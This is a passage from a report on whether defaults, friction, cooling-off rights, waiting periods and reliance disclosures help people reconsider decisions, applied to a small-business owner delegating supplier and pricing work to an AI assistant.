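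Defaults are the best-known structural nudge. They had an average *d* of 0.62 in the original analysis by Mertens and colleagues, and Szaszi and colleagues make an exception for them despite being sceptical about nearly all other nudges. A default works because the outcome happens unless somebody acts. In European countries that register people as organ donors unless they object, registration is nearly 60 percentage points higher than in countries that require people to sign up. DellaVigna and Linos point out that a clinic that books everyone a flu appointment hasn't made vaccination the default, because a patient who does nothing still doesn't get the injection.

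A default is both powerful and awkward because it can change what people do without changing their minds. If the AI's authority to choose suppliers lapsed every three months unless the owner renewed it, she might go back to choosing them herself only because she forgot to renew it. She would get practice at the job again, but that wouldn't show that she wanted the job back.

Changing the effort an option takes usually has a milder influence, since a person still has to choose. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* cites an analysis of healthy-eating studies in which making good food easier to reach worked better than labelling it or displaying it attractively. Friction also works through effort, but by making an option harder to choose.

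Of the four softer responses, disclosure counts as information, a delegation policy as assistance, and a pause as structure, because it adds effort and delay. A skill check-in has no close equivalent in these syntheses because it requires real work, not just a choice.

### Obstacles on phones and betting sites

Most of the nudges in these syntheses encourage people to do something, whereas the friction considered in this report is meant to make them hesitate. The closest evidence on that kind of friction comes from apps. According to the review of earlier work in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, time limits, delays and extra steps have reduced mindless scrolling and made people feel more in control, but have also repeatedly annoyed and frustrated them.

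One sec is an app that people install to limit their use of other apps. When they tap on one they have chosen, such as Instagram, it makes them wait a few seconds and then asks whether they still want to open it. In *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) tracked 280 users for six weeks. Users backed out of 36% of their attempts to open the chosen apps, and by the sixth week they were trying to open them 37% less often than in the first. In a separate experiment with 500 people, the option to back out had the largest effect, and a message inviting reflection did little.

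These numbers are far above 1.4 points, but they describe people who wanted to use their phones less and could delete the app at any time. The field study compared them with their own first week, when their enthusiasm for a new app may have been unusually high or low. It also couldn't show how much of the saved time went to other distractions. For AI, the one sec results are better evidence about friction that users request than about pauses an assistant introduces unexpectedly.

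Twitter tested friction on users who hadn't asked for it. When its software flagged a reply as possibly offensive, Twitter asked the writer to reconsider before posting. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports a randomised experiment in which users who got these prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than a control group. After seeing the prompt, 9% dropped the tweet, 22% revised it and 69% sent it unchanged with one more tap. Prompted users also wrote fewer offensive tweets later.

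In 2020 Twitter also began asking people whether they wanted to read an article before sharing it. They could ignore the question and share at once. Twitter announced that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and that some then decided not to share. Opening an article is a narrow outcome of the kind Saccardo and colleagues warn about, and the announcement gave no figures on whether the effect lasted.

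Gambling is the hardest of these settings because a player in the middle of a long session has a strong urge to continue. *Is "pop-up" messaging in online slot machine gambling effective as a responsible gambling strategy?* (Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths, 2014) studied a site that introduced a message after 1,000 consecutive games, comparing 400,000 sessions from before the change with 400,000 from after it. Nine times as many players stopped at that point after the change, but they were still fewer than one in a hundred of those who saw the message. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) tested a fuller message, which told players how few people play that long and mentioned common false beliefs about winning. The share who stopped rose from 0.67% to 1.39%. Players could close either message and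 carry on. Both studies measured only whether the session ended there, so they can't show whether anyone gambled less that month.

The better message doubled the effect, but almost 99% of players still kept playing. Its content resembles a disclosure to someone who has already taken many small steps, which is uncomfortably close to the owner's position in December. However, she isn't chasing losses and has time to think between decisions, so a similar message might be more likely to affect her.

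The effects of repeated prompts can last longer than any of these studies could measure. In a trial that Mertens and colleagues cite, households that regularly received a letter comparing their energy use with their neighbours' cut consumption by about 2%. Conti and colleagues report that once such letters stop, their effect fades by 10 to 20% a year.

### What to expect from one mild prompt

Adding a single mild prompt to an AI product will probably change one or two decisions in a hundred. People tend to guess higher. When DellaVigna and Linos asked forecasters to predict the nudge units' average effect, the median answer was 4 percentage points, although people who ran nudges professionally came close, at 1.95.

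Whether such a small effect is worthwhile depends on which decisions change. Suppose 200 of 1,000 handovers like that of the suppliers are mistakes that each waste ten hours. If a prompt changes 14 decisions and all of them were mistakes, it saves 140 hours, or about eight minutes per prompt, which narrowly justifies a five-minute interruption. If the prompt is equally likely to change good and bad handovers, only about three of the 14 changes prevent a mistake, which saves 28 hours. The other 11 abandon a useful delegation. If each of those would have saved four hours, users lose about 45 hours, not counting the time spent reading prompts.

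A prompt could also backfire. Before any correction for publication bias, Mertens and colleagues estimated that about 15% of nudges would. A designer therefore needs a large control group, since a test on a few hundred users can't distinguish an effect of one percentage point from chance. At the scale of a popular assistant, an easily added prompt that helps one user in a hundred may be worthwhile. But it will most likely change nothing for any one owner, so if her business depends on her being able to take the work back, the AI will need something stronger than a single message.

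## Do people use a legal right to change their minds?

A right to cancel offers people more than a message does. Cooling-off laws let buyers cancel within a few days without giving a reason. The owner of the kitchen-parts firm has something similar with no time limit. Consumer law has given buyers a right to cancel for about sixty years, long enough to see how many of them use it.

### Salesmen in the living room

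Cooling-off laws began with door-to-door selling. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) traces the American laws to Britain's Hire Purchase Act of 1964, which Michigan followed with its own law a year later. Campaigners argued that people can get away from a salesman in a shop by walking out, but can't do that when he is in their home, and that some signed just to make him leave.

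Salesmen could also hide the total price. In one script from a congressional hearing, an encyclopedia salesman offers ten years of updates for 9 cents a day and gives the family a small coin bank for the dimes. He then suggests adding an extra quarter and dime so that they finish paying in two years. The family would pay about $330 in total, in amounts too small to argue over. Lawmakers hoped that people would add up the total after the salesman left.

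The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, adopted a national rule in 1972 that gives buyers three business days to cancel. Sellers must tell them so in writing and aloud. Under the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* (2015), the rule now covers purchases of $25 or more in the buyer's home, and of $130 or more in other places away from the seller's premises, such as hotel rooms and fairgrounds. It doesn't cover sales conducted entirely by post or telephone or, as the FTC reads it, entirely online. It also exempts arts and crafts sold at fairs, and cars that established dealers sell at auctions or from tents. The purchase must be mainly for personal, family or household use, so the rule wouldn't help the owner with anything she buys for her firm.

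The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most contracts made at a distance, such as online purchases, or away from the seller's premises. For goods, the 14 days start at delivery. A later amendment, due to apply from June 2026, requires businesses that sell through a website or app to provide an online withdrawal function. That makes withdrawing easier, but the buyer still has to think of doing it.

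### What sellers report

In 2010 Sovern's research assistants telephoned 1,875 American businesses to ask how often buyers cancelled. Two hundred answered: 175 home-improvement contractors and 25 gyms. Of these, 155 said they gave customers a written notice of the right to cancel. Of those 155, 35% said that buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said that fewer than 1% did. Only 3% said that 10% or more did.

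Among sellers who gave only the written notice, 53% said buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of sellers who also told buyers in person about the right to cancel. One seller who gave only the notice said that mentioning the right might prompt a cancellation. Sovern suggests that many buyers don't read the notice, and that hearing about the right from the seller makes using it feel acceptable. However, sellers weren't randomly assigned to mention the right, and those who do may also make cancelling easier.

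Asking sellers has other drawbacks. Almost nine in ten of the businesses gave no answers, and Sovern suspects that those that did were more conscientious than the rest, so the pushiest sellers are probably missing. Sellers who worked only door to door had become too rare to survey. Some respondents may have misremembered how many customers backed out, or not wanted to admit it. The percentages also count sellers, not buyers, which can make cancelling look rarer than it is. If 2% of buyers cancel, a contractor who has had only 20 customers has a 67% chance of having had no cancellations.

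Still, an older survey supports the same conclusion. In 1981, researchers working for the FTC questioned more than 1,400 consumers, many of whom had bought something the rule covered. None of these buyers had used the rule to cancel, although about 80% said they had heard about the right before agreeing to the purchase. When asked about their satisfaction, 78% called themselves very satisfied.

### A higher figure from Australia

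Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) gives a very different impression. The state agency commissioned telephone interviews with a random sample of 600 residents and another 900 picked to include enough people who had bought something with a cooling-off period. It estimated that 40% of residents had made such a purchase in the previous two years and that 8% of residents had cancelled one. That is roughly one buyer in five, though the share of contracts cancelled must be lower if people made several purchases each.

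The rules may explain part of the difference, since Victorians had ten days rather than three to cancel most doorstep and telephone sales. Their most common purchases with a cooling-off period were gas and electricity contracts. A household that cancels one of those can usually stay with its old supplier, while one that cancels a new kitchen has to go without it. The Victorian figure is evidence that people sometimes use these rights, but a third of buyers hadn't known about the right when they bought.

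The agency's interviews with businesses also suggest that timing matters. Retirement villages in Victoria had to give people the documents at least 21 days before they could sign, and people then had a three-day cooling-off period after signing. None of the operators interviewed had ever seen anyone cancel in those three days. Builders said that 20 to 25% of customers pulled out during the 12 to 15 weeks of quotes and drawings before the contract, and that the cooling-off period afterwards hardly mattered. The agency interviewed only three businesses of each kind, and anyone with serious doubts had already left by the time of signing. Still, people evidently do back out of large commitments when they can do so by not signing.

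### Silence and satisfaction

In an online experiment with 759 people, Paul Harrison and Josh Newton of Deakin University tested whether buyers who don't cancel a purchase are happy with it. Harrison describes the experiment in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*. The Consumer Action Law Centre, the Australian advocacy group that commissioned the work, reports the main results in *New research shows cooling off doesn't work* (2016).

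Participants made a choice and could later switch to an alternative. In one group, they had to get in touch if they wanted to cancel, as under a cooling-off law, and nobody did. In another, they had to get in touch to confirm their decision, and again nobody did. In the third group, the seller contacted them to ask whether they wanted to opt in, and 30% switched to the alternative.

About three in ten people therefore preferred something else when asked, while similar people who weren't asked did nothing. The fact that nobody acted in two groups probably reflects the use of an online survey, where participants have little at stake and good reason to finish quickly. In a real purchase, some people would call. Even so, the experiment suggests that silence is weak evidence of satisfaction, including when an AI takes its owner's silence as approval of its work.

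### Why people keep what they could return

Inertia partly explains why people don't cancel. Cancelling means finding the form and sending it before the deadline, and Sovern cites research suggesting that people buy believing they will cancel if necessary, then find they don't have time.

Owning something also makes people less willing to give it up. Sovern describes an experiment in which researchers gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to swap. Although nobody had chosen their item, 89% of those with a mug and 90% of those with chocolate kept what they had. In another experiment, people came to prefer a restaurant option because they held a coupon for it. So a buyer may grow attached to a purchase during the cooling-off period even before it arrives. People underestimate this attachment beforehand, much as they underestimate other changes in their tastes.

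People also stick with a choice because they want to be consistent. Once they have chosen, they tend to become more confident in the choice and to discount evidence against it, and Harrison adds that admitting a mistake takes mental effort. Politeness is another reason. In the 1981 survey, 27% of the less satisfied buyers who did nothing said they hadn't wanted to offend the salesperson, though this was a very small group.

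Finally, many problems appear only after the cooling-off period ends. About 82% of buyers in the same survey received their goods after the three days were over. Even a buyer who gets a vacuum cleaner on the day of the sale can't find out within three days that it will break months later. Consumer Affairs Victoria therefore recommends cooling-off periods mainly where people are likely to change their minds, or learn something new, within a few days.

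The right to cancel can also help to make the sale. Of the sellers who answered Sovern's question about this, 31% thought buyers were more willing to buy because they could cancel. Some salespeople in Victoria used the cooling-off period to persuade hesitant customers, telling them they could always change their minds. At one telecommunications company that sold this way, 20% of customers cancelled, and the figure fell to 5% after the company told its staff to stop. Assuring the owner that she can switch off automatic ordering at any time works in the same way, because the assurance, though true, makes her less likely to think hard before she agrees.

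### Could rare use be a good sign?

The telecommunications company also illustrates the best argument for these laws, which is that they change how sellers behave. A seller who expects pushy sales to fall through has a reason to stop being pushy, and then few customers will want to cancel. Before the FTC adopted its rule, officials in several states that already had such laws reported sharp drops in complaints. On this view, Sovern's low figures could be a sign that the laws are working.

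Sovern finds this implausible, because dishonest sellers are unlikely to fear something that rarely happens. The threat of cancellation can work even if no one cancels, but only if sellers believe that buyers would. In his survey, 83% of the sellers who answered said that the right to cancel had cost them nothing or very little. The telecommunications company changed its pitch when one sale in five was falling through.

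An invented example shows how many buyers may need to cancel before a seller reforms. A sales pitch convinces people that a vacuum cleaner is worth $120, and the next day they realise it is worth only $80 to them. The machine costs the seller $50, and each cancelled sale wastes $10 of the seller's time. At a price of $80, everyone keeps the machine and the seller earns $30 per sale. At $120, the seller earns $70 from each buyer who keeps it and loses $10 on each one who cancels. If a share $q$ of these buyers cancel, the lower price is more profitable when

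$$30 > 70(1-q) - 10q,$$

which means when $q$ is more than one half. Below that, the seller does better by overcharging everyone and refunding those who object. (Sovern's one or two in a hundred is a share of all buyers, including satisfied ones, so it isn't directly comparable with $q$.) He quotes two economists, Rekaiti and Van den Bergh, who make the same point about quality: if most customers won't use the right, a seller may prefer to repay the few who do and go on selling poor goods to the rest.

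Sellers can also raise prices, and Consumer Affairs Victoria expects them to pass the cost of cancellations on to all buyers, including those who never cancel. Victorian estate agents complained that some buyers signed for several properties at once and then used the cooling-off period to choose between them. A cancellation fee would discourage this, but it would also put off the people the law is meant to protect. Michel and Stenzel (2021), in *Model-based evaluation of cooling-off policies*, analyse a market in which sellers adapt to the rules, and conclude that neither a cooling-off period nor a return policy is always better.

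Recent Australian evidence doesn't suggest that sellers have reformed. Buyers there have ten business days to cancel a purchase that began with an uninvited sales approach. In a survey by the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), about 40% of people who had made such a purchase in the past two years had regretted at least one (*Misleading and high pressure unsolicited sales practices widespread*). Buyers also reported that only 63% of salespeople had told them about the cooling-off period. The survey can't show how much worse things would be without the right to cancel, but it found that regret is common even with it.

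### Contracts that lapse

If most people do nothing, a law can end the contract unless the buyer confirms it. This idea is nearly as old as cooling-off laws. A model law that the National Consumer Law Center drafted in 1970 would not have bound buyers to sales made away from the seller's premises unless they later confirmed in writing. Harrison proposes that a contract signed at home should lapse unless the buyer contacts the company between 24 and 48 hours later to confirm it. In July 2026 the ACCC recommended replacing the cooling-off period for uninvited sales with a similar rule, under which the buyer would have to confirm separately from the sales conversation before the seller could take payment.

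The proposal uses inertia to protect buyers, and it also gives sellers a reason to find customers who really want the product. Harrison argues that people who want it badly enough will confirm. But in his own experiment, nobody in the group that had to confirm without a reminder did so. If real buyers behaved like that, the rule would cancel the purchases they wanted along with the ones they regretted. He also thinks the rule would work best if the seller couldn't contact the buyer during the confirmation period, to prevent further pressure. In the experiment, though, contact from the seller got people to reconsider. A neutral reminder, such as one from a regulator or a bank, might prompt buyers to reconsider without pressuring them.

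Delay also burdens people, even those who are sure of their decision. Sovern recalls that a 1974 law, RESPA, made American home buyers wait at least twelve days between receiving certain documents and completing the purchase. Angry buyers mobbed a senator at a Green Bay Packers football game and chanted "down with RESPA", and Congress later changed the law.

A dishonest seller could also get around a confirmation step. The law in Victoria let people who bought used cars waive their cooling-off period, and at some dealers 30 to 40% of sales involved a waiver. Buyers often first heard of the waiver when they came to collect the car, and they signed because they wanted to drive it home. A salesperson who already ignores the duty to explain cancellation could just as easily coach a customer through a confirmation. The advocacy group behind the Deakin study favoured confirmation in 2016. By 2026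 it wanted a ban on uninvited selling and criticised the regulator for not supporting one, according to the Consumer Action Law Centre's *ACCC releases blistering report on harms*.

### Delegation with an end date

The owner's right to take work back has most of the weaknesses of a cooling-off period. She has had free Sunday evenings since July and would feel their loss at once if she took back the pricing. She would also have to admit that she gave away too much. Her right has no deadline, which is more generous than any consumer law, but it also means she has no particular day on which to consider using it.

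A grant of authority that expires unless she renews it would set such a day. Whether it is better than a standing right depends on what a lapse costs her. Suppose that nobody acts under either arrangement, as in the Deakin experiment. Let $w$ be the share of grants that users would want to end if they thought about it, $L$ the loss when such a grant continues, and $c$ the cost when a grant the user still wants lapses by accident. Expiry is then the better default when

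$$wL > (1-w)c.$$

If one grant in five is unwanted and each unwanted grant wastes ten hours, expiry is better as long as an accidental lapse wastes less than two and a half hours. When the grant runs out, the AI could keep finding suppliers but ask her to approve each order until she renewed it, which would take her a few minutes. If it stopped ordering altogether and the firm ran out of valves, she could lose days to a single accidental lapse. Expiry should therefore return the AI to its previous, more limited role instead of stopping the work.

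The AI should also ask her before the grant runs out, since the Deakin participants reconsidered only when someone asked. Sovern's results suggest asking her directly rather than on a settings page or in an email about updated terms. The AI might ask, "My permission to choose suppliers ends on Friday. Do you want me to continue, or would you like to take some of it back?" If she doesn't reply, the grant should lapse, because with automatic renewal the delegation would again continue through inertia.

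It also matters who asks the owner whether to renew. A company that earns more when she delegates more has a seller's incentives, and it could word the question so that renewing looks like the only sensible answer, or have a single button renew all her grants. She could protect herself by having her accountant raise the subject, or by putting the date in her own calendar. For a family member or a small business, that may be more reliable than counting on the provider to ask fairly.

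The renewal date should fall when she has something new to consider. Three days after she hands her suppliers over to the AI, she will know only that it found a cheaper one. After three months, she can judge the arrangement by late deliveries, returned parts and a full set of accounts. The first renewal date should also come while she can still do the job herself.

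## Does a wait before deciding lead to different choices?

The Victorian builders lost a fifth or more of their customers before the contract and hardly any afterwards. A waiting period puts the delay at that earlier point, after people learn what the choice is but before they can make it or act on it. Imas and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether such a delay changes what people choose.

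### An hour before work

The first experiment had 122 participants, recruited through an online labour market and paid $20 each for about three hours. They counted the zeros in tables of zeros and ones, which took roughly a minute per table. Everyone had two one-hour work periods and chose how to split the tables between them. Postponing the work usually meant doing more of it. At the steepest penalty, a participant could count 40 tables in the first period, 60 in the second, or some mixture. Finishing early gave people free time but didn't end the session any sooner, so postponing everything at that penalty only added 20 minutes of counting.

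The four groups differed in when they learned about the options, when they chose and when they worked:

| Group | Order of events | Average tables put in the earlier period (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Learn, choose, work | 30.4 |
| Waiting period | Learn, wait an hour, choose, work | 35.4 |
| Delay control | Wait an hour, learn, choose, work | 29.1 |
| Planning ahead | Learn, choose, wait an hour, work | 31.6 |

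Without a wait, 46% of choices put all the work in the earlier period. After an hour's wait, 73% did.

The delay control group also sat through an idle hour and started work at the same point in the session as the waiting group, but they hadn't yet seen the options. They chose much as if they hadn't waited, so the later start alone doesn't explain the waiting group's choices. The hour helped only people who had seen the options and could think about them.

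The planning group provides a test of whether present bias explains the result. These people chose an hour ahead, so neither work period was immediate. If present bias made people postpone work, planning ahead should have helped at least as much as waiting, but it helped much less. Imas and colleagues say it had only 40% of the effect of waiting, while the averages in the table imply about a quarter. The small gain over the immediate group could also be due to chance.

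The theory of present bias supports having the owner agree today to an arrangement that starts later, much like planning ahead, but this experiment supports having her sleep on the decision, much like the waiting period.

With only about 30 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain, and the data fit anything from about one to about nine extra tables in the earlier period. When postponing carried no penalty, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. This pattern would be expected if thinking helps people notice which option means less work, but the experiment was too small to show that the penalty made the difference.

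The online participants might also have used the hour to ask someone for advice. Imas and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 72 people in a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, where they banned phones and conversation. The wait increased the work people did early by 14%, compared with 17% online.

Right after choosing, the laboratory participants answered puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. One asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the right one is 5 cents. On the three classic puzzles, people who had waited got 2.00 right on average and the others got 1.97. The wait had led them to think about the choice they knew was coming, but it hadn't made them more reflective in general. If the owner spends a weekend thinking about her suppliers, she probably won't be any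 more careful on Monday about what else she delegates.

### A coupon for flour

The third experiment took place at a small family-run grocery in Bukavu, in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, where 258 customers received a coupon for cassava flour, a staple food. The coupon was worth one bag of about a kilogram on the first day they could use it, plus another bag for each day they kept it, up to five bags in total. Some customers could use it at once, while the others had to wait until the next day, when the same schedule began. Among customers who didn't have to wait, 25% used the coupon on the first possible day, for a single bag, compared with 9% of those who did.

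The groups in the shop experiment differed in more than the wait. Customers who could use the coupon at once were already in the shop, whereas those in the waiting group had to come back whatever they chose. Some customers may also have doubted that the shop would honour the coupon later. Most customers came in every day, and adjusting for distance and trust made little difference, but Imas and colleagues still treat this experiment as weaker evidence than the other two.

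The wait doesn't seem to have led people to take home more flour, either. Among customers who let the first date pass, those in the waiting group used their coupons 0.73 days sooner than the others, enough to cancel the gain from fewer people settling for one bag. One likely reason is that anyone in the other group who kept the coupon on the first day also had a night to think. The wait prevented the hastiest choice, but people already inclined to keep their coupons may not have needed it.

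All three experiments involved small stakes and lasted between a few hours and a few days. Imas and colleagues leave open how long a wait needs to be, whether it should come with a suggestion to think, and whether it stops working when people meet it repeatedly. The samples were also small. Academic nudge trials, which also had small samples, found much larger effects than nudge units did, so the effect might be smaller in a product that asked millions of people to wait.

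### Handguns and passing impulses

Some American states make people wait between buying a handgun and receiving it, typically for two to seven days. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, compared changes in deaths between states that adopted such laws and states that didn't. Using data from 1970 to 2014, they estimated that a waiting period reduced gun homicides by 17%. They got the same figure for the 1990s, when the federal Brady Act temporarily imposed a five-day wait on 19 states. They also found 7 to 11% fewer gun suicides over the full period, but that result didn't hold up when they accounted for each state's long-term trend.

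Later studies have mostly weakened the finding on homicides. Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, modelled several gun laws together, which reduces the risk of crediting one law with another's effect. They estimated that waiting periods alone reduced gun homicides by 1%, with a plausible range from 13% fewer to 14% more. They estimated a 2% fall in gun suicides, again with a range that included no effect. Medical Xpress (2018) describes another study that found no consistent evidence of fewer homicides.

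The evidence on suicide is somewhat stronger, although the estimates vary a lot. In *Age and Suicide Impulsivity*, Donohue, Cai and Ravi argue that the usual statistical method may have inflated earlier results. Using a different method, they found that gun purchase delays reduced gun suicides by 6.1% among people aged 21 to 34. The reductions in older groups were below 3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, according to a 2024 National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Impulsivity, Firearm Purchase Delay Laws, and Suicides*. Donohue, Cai and Ravi conclude that suicide is more often impulsive among the young.

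Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S*, reach a different conclusion about age. They estimate that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides by 12% overall and by 40% among people over 55, and they find that longer waits prevent more deaths. But when states repealed their waiting periods, firearm suicides among people over 55 fell by 5.1%, which is hard to reconcile with such a large benefit from adopting them. How the effect varies with age is therefore unsettled.

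Powell (2026), in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, estimates that after Wisconsin ended its 48-hour wait in 2015, handgun suicides were about 30% higher than they would otherwise have been. The direction matches most of the other suicide estimates, but one state's result can't establish the size of the effect elsewhere. Powell also cites a 2020 review that found "moderate evidence" that waiting periods reduce gun suicides, which still seems a fair description.

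These laws work differently from the hour in the counting experiment. The wait can save the life of a person in crisis even if they never think carefully about the purchase, because the crisis may pass before the gun arrives. Most delegation involves no such crisis. A week later, the owner would still have been spending her Sundays on the price list. A gun death is also a single irreversible event, whereas her dependence grew over months.

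Two limits of waiting periods for buying guns also apply to delegation. A delay has less effect on someone who already owns a gun. In the same way, a wait before the AI takes over the suppliers doesn't affect the emails and prices it already handles. A delay also has less effect where people can easily avoid it. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarises a 2025 study by Arnold and Priestley, who found that the laws reduced gun suicides by about 5%. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. The business owner can similarly avoid a wait by opening an AI tool without one in another browser tab.

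### A day's wait to buy crypto

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, requires anyone buying cryptoassets such as Bitcoin from a firm for the first time to wait at least 24 hours. Sheldon Mills, then its head of consumers and competition, said research showed that many people regretted a hasty decision, according to Blockworks' *UK Regulator’s New Crypto Rules Include ‘Cooling-off Period’ for Investors*. The wider rules took effect in October 2023, but firms could ask to postpone the waiting period until January 2024.

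The 24 hours start when a customer asks to see an offer they can act on and end when the firm shows it. The firm must then ask whether the customer wants to continue or leave, giving both options equal prominence, so the customer has to act to go ahead. The regulator calls this a cooling-off period, but it comes before the purchase, unlike the right to cancel a doorstep sale.

A possible weakness of the design is that the offer comes after the wait, so customers could spend the day knowing little about what they will be choosing. Imas and colleagues' results from the delay control group suggest that having this information during the wait may be what makes it useful. The FCA's *Assessing firms' compliance with 'back end' cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024), a review of a sample of firms, praises several that described the products and their risks at the start.

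All the firms in the review had introduced the 24-hour wait, but many handled other parts of the sign-up process badly. Several didn't offer a clear choice between continuing and leaving, or made one option more prominent. Some gave little or no reason for the delay, or didn't mention it until customers were well into signing up, which the FCA thought could frustrate them. Some let customers deposit money during the wait without explaining the withdrawal fee, so customers who changed their minds might have had to pay to leave.

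The review covered the firms' procedures and didn't measure how many customers changed their minds. Ownership figures are weak evidence of the wait's effect because they depend on crypto prices and include people who bought before the rules existed. The FCA reported in 2024 that crypto ownership was still rising after the rules began. The share of British adults who owned any then fell from 12% in 2024 to 8% in 2025, according to The Block's *FCA finds crypto ownership fell to 8% in the UK*.

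A better test would compare similar first-time customers with and without the wait, count how many in each group left, and ask months later whether those who bought regretted it. Firms already record a lot about how customers move through the process, but the FCA found that most couldn't explain how they would use the data to improve it. An AI company that introduced a wait could run this comparison from the first day.

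### People who have already decided

A wait may only postpone what someone wants if they have already thought the choice through. Imas and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Andersen and colleagues in which extra time to reflect didn't change how people behaved in games about sharing money and cheating. The study that Medical Xpress describes didn't directly measure the effect of waiting periods on mass shootings, but it argued that a few days' delay is less likely to interrupt them than other homicides because people tend to plan them for longer.

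Some American states require patients to wait a day or more between counselling and an abortion. A patient who made up her mind before the first appointment gains nothing from the delay. If the rule requires two visits, she may also have to pay for a second journey and lose another day's wages. The rule's possible benefit depends on how many patients are still undecided when they arrive. If five in a hundred are, the other 95 face the delay and any extra expense without benefit, and some of the five would have taken more time anyway.

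Postponing delegation to an AI usually does less harm. If the owner plans to let it choose suppliers for the next two years, a two-day wait uses less than 0.3% of that time, but the same wait before sending a single quote could lose her the sale. A wait therefore suits standing authority much better than an individual task, and the AI can often separate the two. If a supplier lets her down on Friday afternoon, the AI can find a replacement for that order immediately and leave the question of future orders until Monday.

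The AI can also ask the owner whether she has already thought about the change. If she has spent a month discussing it with her accountant, she shouldn't have to wait another weekend. Some people will falsely say yes to get on with the job, but they will be no worse off than if there were no wait.

### Which handovers are worth a wait

The November decision about suppliers is quite a good candidate for a wait. The choice is new and distinct, the AI proposed a replacement within an hour, and the owner has dealt with suppliers for years, so she can imagine what might go wrong. Before the wait, the AI should explain which purchases it would make, what she would no longer see, and how she could take the work back. If it asks her to sleep on the idea and gives her the details on Monday, she will be much like someone in the delay control group.

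Even with those details, her choice is harder than the one in the experiment. The participants could compare 40 tables with 60, but she can't look up how well she will know the market after two years away from it. A concrete question, such as whom she would call if the AI's supplier failed, may help her more than another day to decide.

A few handovers are more like the handgun cases. Late one evening, after an argument with a supplier, she might tell the AI to take over all purchasing permanently. She may feel differently the next morning, so a short delay could work even if she doesn't think about it overnight. The AI would need some sign that the request was unusual for her, since many people make sensible plans late at night.

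The change to her emails in April was different because she had been reading the AI's drafts for months and had good evidence about how it wrote. Waiting a night would have given her little more to consider, and she would probably have made the same choice.

Waiting before every small step would be even worse, for the same reason that a uniform burden failed in the thirty-step model. The AI would do better to ask her to wait once after several steps and use that time to consider them all together, including the ones she agreed to months ago.

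## Does showing people how much they rely on AI change how they use it?

Before the owner takes a weekend to think about her suppliers, the AI can tell her how much of the firm's work it already does. To do that, it needs a way to measure her dependence. Hours of use are easy to record but misleading. They include time she spends arguing with the AI about a price, which keeps her in practice, but leave out the prices the AI sets without her.

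### What the AI would have to count

The share of work she has delegated, which Huang and Vishnoi use in their model, is a better start. If the AI prices 95 of the 100 quotes the firm sends in November, the share is 95%. But this figure doesn't distinguish quotes she went through line by line from quotes she never saw.

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, look inside the task instead. They record the steps a person takes with an AI tool, $n$, and estimate the steps an average person would need without it, $m$. The score is the fraction of steps saved:

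$$\frac{m-n}{m}.$$

If a quote takes ten steps by hand and two with the AI, the score is 0.8.

In a test of the measure, 40 freelance developers built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. People rely on tools more when they are rushed, so a sound measure should be higher in the one-hour group, and it was (0.45, compared with 0.31 in the four-hour group). The share of AI-written code that developers kept and their own ratings of mental effort didn't reliably differ between the groups. Developers with higher scores generally understood their finished code less well. But some with fairly high scores understood it well, apparently because they had used the AI to learn, so a high score doesn't by itself indicate a problem.

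The score also applies only when the person takes part in the task, and by December the owner plays no part in most quotes. At that point, it matters more whether she still checks them. The AI's log could show how many prices she opened before they went out and how many she changed. She may be changing fewer because the prices have improved, but if she has stopped opening them, she can't know whether they have.

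The log can also show when she last priced a job without help. That date is only a rough guide to how much skill she has lost, because someone who priced parts by hand for fifteen years may forget little in six months.

These counts come fairly close to what users mean by dependence. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) associated dependence with constant use, wanting to save time, delegation and a loss of ability. Some said they could no longer start a project without brainstorming with an AI.

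None of the counts has an obvious danger level. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) notes that research on AI-assisted decisions has a fairly clear threshold, which is accepting wrong or harmful output. It finds no equivalent for emotional reliance, so it looks for patterns across many conversations, such as compulsive use or use that reduces a person's autonomy. The owner falls between these cases. Most of the AI's prices are right, so a test for wrong output would not reveal a problem even if she could no longer produce a quote herself.

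### A good disclosure and a poor one

Suppose the owner asks the AI in November to take over dealing with suppliers, and it replies: "You have used this assistant for 212 hours this year, more than 90% of businesses your size. Relying too much on AI can weaken your skills." Even if all of that is true, it doesn't help her decide about suppliers. She doesn't know whether the other businesses use AI sensibly, and she might even be pleased to be ahead of them.

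A more useful reply would be: "Since July I have set 640 of your prices. You changed 31 of them, the last in September, and you haven't priced a job yourself since June. If I choose suppliers as well, you will no longer deal with them directly. I can't tell from my records how well you would price a job today. Shall I go ahead, do it for three months only, or leave things as they are?" She would then know how much she has already delegated, what the next step would add, and what the AI can't tell, and the decision would still be hers.

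The second message deliberately contains no verdict, because automatic verdicts about reliance are easy to get wrong. In *AI-Wrapped*, Fang, Karny and colleagues (2026) gave 82 American adults a playful report on their own chats from 2025, covering 48,495 conversations. The software picked three "red flags" and three "green flags" for every participant, however that person used AI. The 73% flagged for over-reliance on AI in managing their emotional and professional lives is therefore a less alarming figure than it sounds, and 55% of participants were in both the largest red group and the largest green one.

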